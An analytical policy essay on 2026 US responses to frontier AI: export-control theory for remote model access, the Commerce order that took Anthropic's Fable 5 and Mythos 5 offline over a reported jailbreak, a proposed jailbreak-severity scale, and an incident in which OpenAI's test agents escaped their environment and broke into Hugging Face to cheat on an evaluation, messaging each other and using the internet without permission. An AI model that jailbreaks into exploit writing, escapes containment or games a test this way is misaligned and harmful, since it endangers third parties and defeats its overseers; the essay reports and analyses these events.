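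The treatment of cloud services supports the same conclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned in 2009 that a company renting out computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. In 2014 it issued an advisory opinion on online stores whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it, which is close to how people use a hosted AI model (BIS, 2014). According to Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014), the opinion reaffirmed that purely cloud-based services are generally outside the export rules, though some common practices of cloud providers can bring them under those rules.

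The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. If a rival can reproduce the model's abilities from enough replies, giving that rival access resembles transferring the technology slowly. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, because it has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted its models' capabilities this way.

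The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reverse-engineer the source code from it with great effort. The essay argues by analogy that access to a model should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled.

The comparison with object code is stronger for a Canadian using the model in Boston than for one in Toronto. The exclusion for object code appears only in the rule on deemed exports, so sending object code to Canada is an export like sending any other software. Even when the user is in Toronto, the government has to identify a controlled item that left the country. Distillation takes a great many queries, so the risk of it would justify limits on volume or on suspected copiers more readily than a ban on a Canadian who asks one question.

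A little-noticed provision may help the government more. Since December 2024 the regulations have controlled software keys, which let people use a piece of software, at the same level as the software. A login or access key for an AI model arguably fits that description. BIS probably wrote the provision for installed products, where the customer already has the software and needs a key to unlock it. But the wording is broad enough that a government lawyer would have good reason to try applying it to AI models.

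Even if access is an export, an is-informed letter needs a suitable legal basis. The June letter cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals generally, including Canadians. It also cited a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, which may be a better fit. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein finds the framework plausible on its face, but he also doubts that remote use is an export. The access theory looks weakest for foreigners inside the United States, because the government's argument there depends entirely on the word "release".

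### Published software and informational materials

The regulations do not cover software that has become public. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception. That seems optimistic, because the software must be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and Anthropic's customers could subscribe to its models but could not obtain or redistribute the weights.

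The exception fits open-weight models much better, because weights that the developer lets people share freely are probably outside the regulations altogether. Export law is therefore of little use after a disaster involving an open-weight model, though it can still reach a closed model with similar abilities.

That difference bears on a choice Hoefer identifies. Officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary abilities not available elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if that ability is available elsewhere. The narrower test avoids burdening American companies for no benefit, but it requires officials to know what every rival model can do. The broader test is easier to administer and lets a government act before a dangerous ability spreads. Hoefer notes that CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, can already assess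 such abilities, but no published standard links its findings to restrictions.

Sanctions law is broader than export control law because it covers dealings with foreigners even when nothing is exported. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. But the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the sanctions statute to control "informational materials", which include books, films, news and arguably a chatbot's replies. A company called Legion Legaltech raised this argument in a lawsuit over the Anthropic order on 23 June 2026. The amendment does not limit the 2018 Act, so it would be a greater obstacle if the government switched to sanctions law.

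The Harvard essay also argues that a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American information technology is a poor fit. The order was designed for imports and requires officials to determine who is a foreign adversary, which would be hard to do for every non-American in the world.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the question by letting BIS extend existing controls to remote use of an item if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate sponsors, who had introduced their version a month earlier, acknowledged that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces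 Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill had not become law by mid-November (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover foreigners' use of American software over the internet. BIS itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. This is useful evidence against the access theory, but it is not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that officials may already have. Even if the bill becomes law, it might not settle whether export controls cover chatbots. Its supporters were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief supporting the bill, criticises the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow.

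BIS acted without the bill. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) estimates that the threshold equals the computing power of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is based in the United States.

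BIS says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rental arrangements, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale doubts that the agency has statutory authority for all of the new rule, because the rule appears to regulate the service of providing computing power as well as the chips. Still, BIS tied the requirement to hardware abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence.

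As well as covering raw computing power, the rule requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply AI models for companies in the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But it does not cover chips installed in the United States, because they have not been exported. Serving a model to Chinese companies from Malaysia may therefore require a licence, while serving the same model to them from Virginia would not under this rule.

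## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. By that night Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, three days after releasing them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials acted because they feared misuse after learning of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, but nobody had shown that the jailbreak had led to any harm.

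### The voluntary review and the release

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

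The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department therefore did not violate the order when it used export law ten days later, although developers who had read the first clause had reason to be surprised.

The review did not yet exist when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had introduced an earlier Mythos model in April and warned that its ability to find security flaws made it too risky for general release. Fable 5, the public version, relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations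 and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

Anthropic had consulted the government before the release. The company reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The British institute did make some progress, developing a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it to longer tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

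How far the government had agreed to the release is disputed. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had received several notices and had not objected. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* cited people close to the matter who went further, saying that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch. If they are right, part of the department had approved a model that its secretary restricted within days.

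### Amazon's report and the letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use to break into a system. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first, then called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

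It is unclear why Amazon reported a company in which it had such a large stake. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. The Irish Times reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was understood to have raised concerns about frontier models in general, rather than about Anthropic alone.

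Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Anthropic did not take them down. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

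Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners on its own staff. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not mention the jailbreak or explain why officials thought this might happen. California had given much fuller reasons for its order against Cruise.

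The Commerce Department's order did not bar Americans from using the two models, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The scope of the restriction was also a poor match for the danger, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak without violating the order.

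### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the model

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote (New Kerala, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he also said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

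Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, arguing that it had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation and so could hardly dismiss a way to unlock it. Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

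Anthropic said it received a deadline without an explanation. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the jailbreak did not amount to a general failure of the safeguards.

Both sides agree that officials wanted Fable 5 offline and that Anthropic declined, but they disagree about whether the company had a fair chance to fix the model. Security experts told The Irish Times that a repair would take weeks of research and might not prevent new jailbreaks. If so, "fix it or withdraw it" meant withdrawing it, at least for a while. But that also weakens Anthropic's complaint about the 90 minutes, because it could have paused the model within that time and argued afterwards. By pausing, Anthropic would have lost customers and revenue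 and conceded a standard that it considered impossible for any developer to meet.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, the company said it gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

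Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, largely agreed. Anthropic had given her the report, but she formed her own judgement of it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

Anthropic's description of the jailbreak changed somewhat between its two statements. On 12 June it mentioned only a small number of minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that the model had once produced code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's later post on its safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, and says that automatic exploit generation is blocked. A simple demonstration is far from a working attack on a power grid, but it is closer to what the safeguards were supposed to stop than the company's phrase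 "routine defensive cybersecurity work" suggests.

The comparison tests also leave part of the government's concern unanswered. They show that attackers gained little from what Amazon extracted, but not how much more someone could have extracted with further effort from a model whose unrestricted version Anthropic itself considered dangerous. Anthropic's answer is that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

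The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, was better placed to judge. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If accurate, this is a significant endorsement, because it comes from the department that issued the order and covers the safeguards in place at the time. But the public learned of it from Anthropic, without test results that outsiders could examine.

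The government offered no comparable evidence in public. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not say what the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company. Anthropic also said nobody had told it of a Fable 5 jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

### The partial approval and the repair

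Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and talks continued almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder, became one of the main negotiators and met Lutnick. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

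Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 remained blocked. That sequence is understandable because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5, the public version, depended on the classifiers that Amazon had got past. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Glasswing before the order, more than were on the new approved list. Semafor had reported that officials were worried about a partner with close ties to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

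Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. By its own measurements, the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so outsiders cannot tell how much usefulness customers lost when Anthropic closed a gap that, in its view, had exposed nothing new.

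Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. But the administration's executive order had disclaimed any power of approval four weeks earlier.

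### Anthropic's commitments

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments. Anthropic set out four more detailed ones in its own announcement. Neither the letter nor the announcement is known to appoint anyone to check compliance, so the last column of the table gives an assessment of who could notice a breach.

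| Commitment | Where Anthropic's promise appears | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Look for security risks and deal with them | Lutnick's letter | CAISI, when it has access to test the safeguards |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future releases | Lutnick's letter | The Commerce Department, as the other party to the work |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Lutnick's letter | Mainly Anthropic, which sees how people use its models |
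| Give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Anthropic's announcement | Government testers, who would know if a model came out without their seeing it |
| Investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and let them test the repairs | Anthropic's announcement | Officials for the repairs, mainly Anthropic for the notices |
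| Provide staff and computing power for joint security research | Anthropic's announcement | The agencies that receive them |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry | Anthropic's announcement | Anyone who follows the published drafts |

Lutnick gave the letter's three commitments some force by reserving the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them. He reserved the same right if circumstances changed, so keeping the commitments does not guarantee that the models stay online. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by lawyers who had sued over the order, notes that the letter sets no criteria for a new restriction and provides no hearing or appeal. In mid-July the commitments' specific terms were still secret.

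The four commitments in the announcement are public promises. They probably describe how Anthropic meant to carry out the first three, but nothing published makes them enforceable on their own. Cruise's federal consent order was public and had a reporting schedule and an end date, whereas Anthropic's arrangement has no known end date and no independent monitor.

The threat behind it also depends on an untested legal theory that using a model over the internet is an export. If a court rejected that theory, Lutnick could not lawfully reimpose most of the restriction. Anthropic still had strong reasons to cooperate rather than test the theory in court. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing.

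### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic responded by drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

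- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance when no fix is possible soon, but may not lower it. If the first score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

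By that rule, Amazon's discovery would probably have been rated at or near the bottom, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. The draft therefore builds in the argument Anthropic had made to the government. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and a separate set of four criteria that CNAS proposed on 26 June also treats abilities already available elsewhere as low in severity. CNAS would add the depth of a jailbreak, meaning whether it works only in a single exchange or also when the model carries out long tasks as an agent.

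The proposals differ more over who should do the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and then recommend a response proportionate to the risk. Anthropic's draft is mainly for developers, though governments could use it as a common vocabulary. The draft would not have settled the June dispute unless officials had accepted the company's scores or produced their own.

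### Allies, customers and a lawsuit

The order made no exception for allies. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Several European politicians concluded that their countries needed AI of their own.

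Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose. She said allied governments were supposed to be using these models at that moment to strengthen their cyber defences, and that the order stopped them. The order did not interrupt attackers who used other models. It is hard to estimate how much security the allies lost in the 18 days, and nobody appears to have done so.

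The order hurt American customers, though it was not addressed to them. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and claimed that the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Its complaint argued that the department had exceeded the export statutes and that Legion had a contractual right to use the model, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The claim of "existential" harm is somewhat hard to believe in full, since the model had been on the market for only three days before the shutdown.

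Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful. Short restrictions are difficult to challenge because the customer's losses continue while the court prepares to hear the case, and once the government lifts the order, a judge has little left to cancel. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, now advises companies to address government-ordered shutdowns in their contracts. Typical terms cover brief outages and long failures, and an 18-day suspension falls between them.

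### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, during the talks. For about a month it had been showing the government what the model could do, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and planned a general release within weeks.

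OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company complied, but objected that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

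No order compelled OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI made the decision two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's best models offline. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not risk defying the White House. OpenAI's behaviour supports that prediction. The arrangement also resembled the executive order's voluntary review, which officials were still designing, so OpenAI might have accepted something similar without Anthropic's example.

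### Criticism and defence of the order

The order drew criticism from people who usually disagree about regulation. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift it and adopt a new process for assessing risks, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, warned against impulsive decisions and political favouritism, Japan Today reported. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme concern for national security.

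In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing standard. They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 export statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. An administration official had partly answered the question about other models, telling Axios that Mythos had set a new bar and that any model at or above it would have to go through the government before release. That was a rough standard, but developers could not apply it without knowing how officials measured the bar.

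The secrecy did practical harm. Lutnick's letter did not specify which defect worried him, and customers could not judge how long the shutdown would last. There may be sound reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, but they do not explain leaving it out of a confidential letter to the developer. The harm to Anthropic was limited because Amazon had already shared its findings with the company and officials had given it some evidence verbally.

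It is harder to tell whether the government singled out Anthropic for political reasons. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its exclusion from military contracts, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used the order to repeat his criticism of the company. Sacks denied any connection. The warnings from Amazon and other companies, the quick partial approval and the similar request to OpenAI suggest that the security concern was genuine. It is less clear that officials would have treated a company they liked as harshly. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market throughout, even though it could reproduce what Amazon had found.

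Anthropic had also helped to create the alarm. Reed Albergotti, a technology editor, argued that it had been the leading lobbyist for the government to take AI's dangers seriously and had to accept some responsibility for an overreaction (Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). His argument has some merit. A company that describes a model as too dangerous for the public should expect officials to react strongly when someone reports a flaw in its safeguards, though that doesn't mean any flaw justifies a worldwide shutdown.

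The best defence of the order is that the government had no other quick way to stop a release. Neither the executive order nor any law passed by Congress provided one. If officials believed that a foreign military might already be using the jailbreak, waiting for a new statute would have been unreasonable. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

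That defence justifies the speed of the order more than its form. Lutnick could have described the jailbreak in a confidential annex, set conditions for lifting the order or exempted close allies, all without new legislation. He also relied, perhaps unintentionally, on Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality. A developer that verified every customer's passport could have kept serving Americans on the night of 12 June, including any who knew the jailbreak.

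## The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 and the US response

On 21 July 2026, less than six weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI admitted that AI agents it was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This was a loss-of-control incident because nobody had asked the models to carry out the attack, whereas officials had acted in June because they feared what people might do with a model. By early December, no binding federal order over the July incident had become public. The White House obtained voluntary promises from six companies, California went to court, and OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work on its own terms.

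### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of how well they could attack software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its public products to measure the most its models could do. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to cheat. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part.

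Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that California's attorney general puts the number of agents at about 700. The known damage was modest for an intrusion on this scale, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

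Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring flagged. Its staff removed the intruder, reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous agents but could not tell which model the agents ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

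On 19 July a security alert about OpenAI's own network led its staff to the agents. A day later the staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. It therefore took four days from the public announcement to identify the agents as the attackers, and this happened because they had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face might eventually have identified them without that alert, since its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

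OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of hacking test and advised that it did not need to stop. Agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

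OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic said that Claude had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* listed this disclosure under a headline about whether this was a real worry or marketing. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI had meanwhile begun a wider review of its models' activity, and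 by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Washington's first response

Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was "monitoring" the incident two days after OpenAI's admission. The voluntary review that President Trump had ordered in June was due to start soon, but it covered only models that developers were about to release. It did not cover a research model that would never go on sale, however dangerous the tests were.

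In August, 31 members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its internal logs and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI replied on 2 September, describing its alerts and the automatic shutdown systems it was building, but it did not hand over the logs. Casar called this "deeply concerning", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. Unlike a subpoena, the lawmakers' letter did not compel OpenAI to answer. Two other House members had already introduced a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

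The Commerce Department does not publish its is-informed letters, so it is hard to prove that no federal order exists. But OpenAI has described its restrictions at length and presents them as its own decisions. Anthropic announced the June order within hours of receiving it, and a similar order to OpenAI would have been hard to keep secret.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

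- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The text is about a page long. It has no penalties or means of enforcement, and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

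On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They have until about the start of February 2027 (120 days) to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force as a body that consults and reports, and its announced job did not include supervising the companies whose agents had escaped.

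The accord's defenders can point to who signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of audits and reviews, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord also took effect immediately, while Congress was still debating similar bills. It says that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

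Critics can point to the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden brokered with a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Crowell & Moring point out that the models have become much more powerful since then, while the federal approach has stayed voluntary. OpenAI signed the 2023 commitments, but they did not prevent the July 2026 intrusion. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, accused Trump of not taking AI's dangers seriously, NDTV Profit reported.

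The accord improves on the earlier pledges in one respect. In 2023, companies promised internal and external testing before they released a model, which would not have covered a research model that stayed inside OpenAI. The 2026 text covers training, and its clause on hacking addresses what had just gone wrong. Much of the rest describes arrangements that OpenAI already had in July, including a board committee on safety and years of experience with outside evaluators, which did not prevent the agents from escaping.

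The promise of outside checks has had some results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and linked the agreements to the accord. The assessors get access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

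The accord may have had little to do with the November agreements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised embedded evaluators with the same access as employees on 12 September, more than two weeks before the accord was signed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. The assessors also differ from the independent monitors that a regulator can impose, because OpenAI selected them and no authority expects their reports.

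### California's lawsuit

California went further than the federal government. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

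The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Both are much older than frontier AI. The duty to report a loss of control under SB 53, the state's new AI law, was of little use because nobody had been hurt.

Bonta wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order to make OpenAI change its practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order matters most. It could let a judge decide whether OpenAI's tests are safe enough, which no federal official had tried to do. No court had ruled on the allegations by the time of the first reports, and a case like this can take years.

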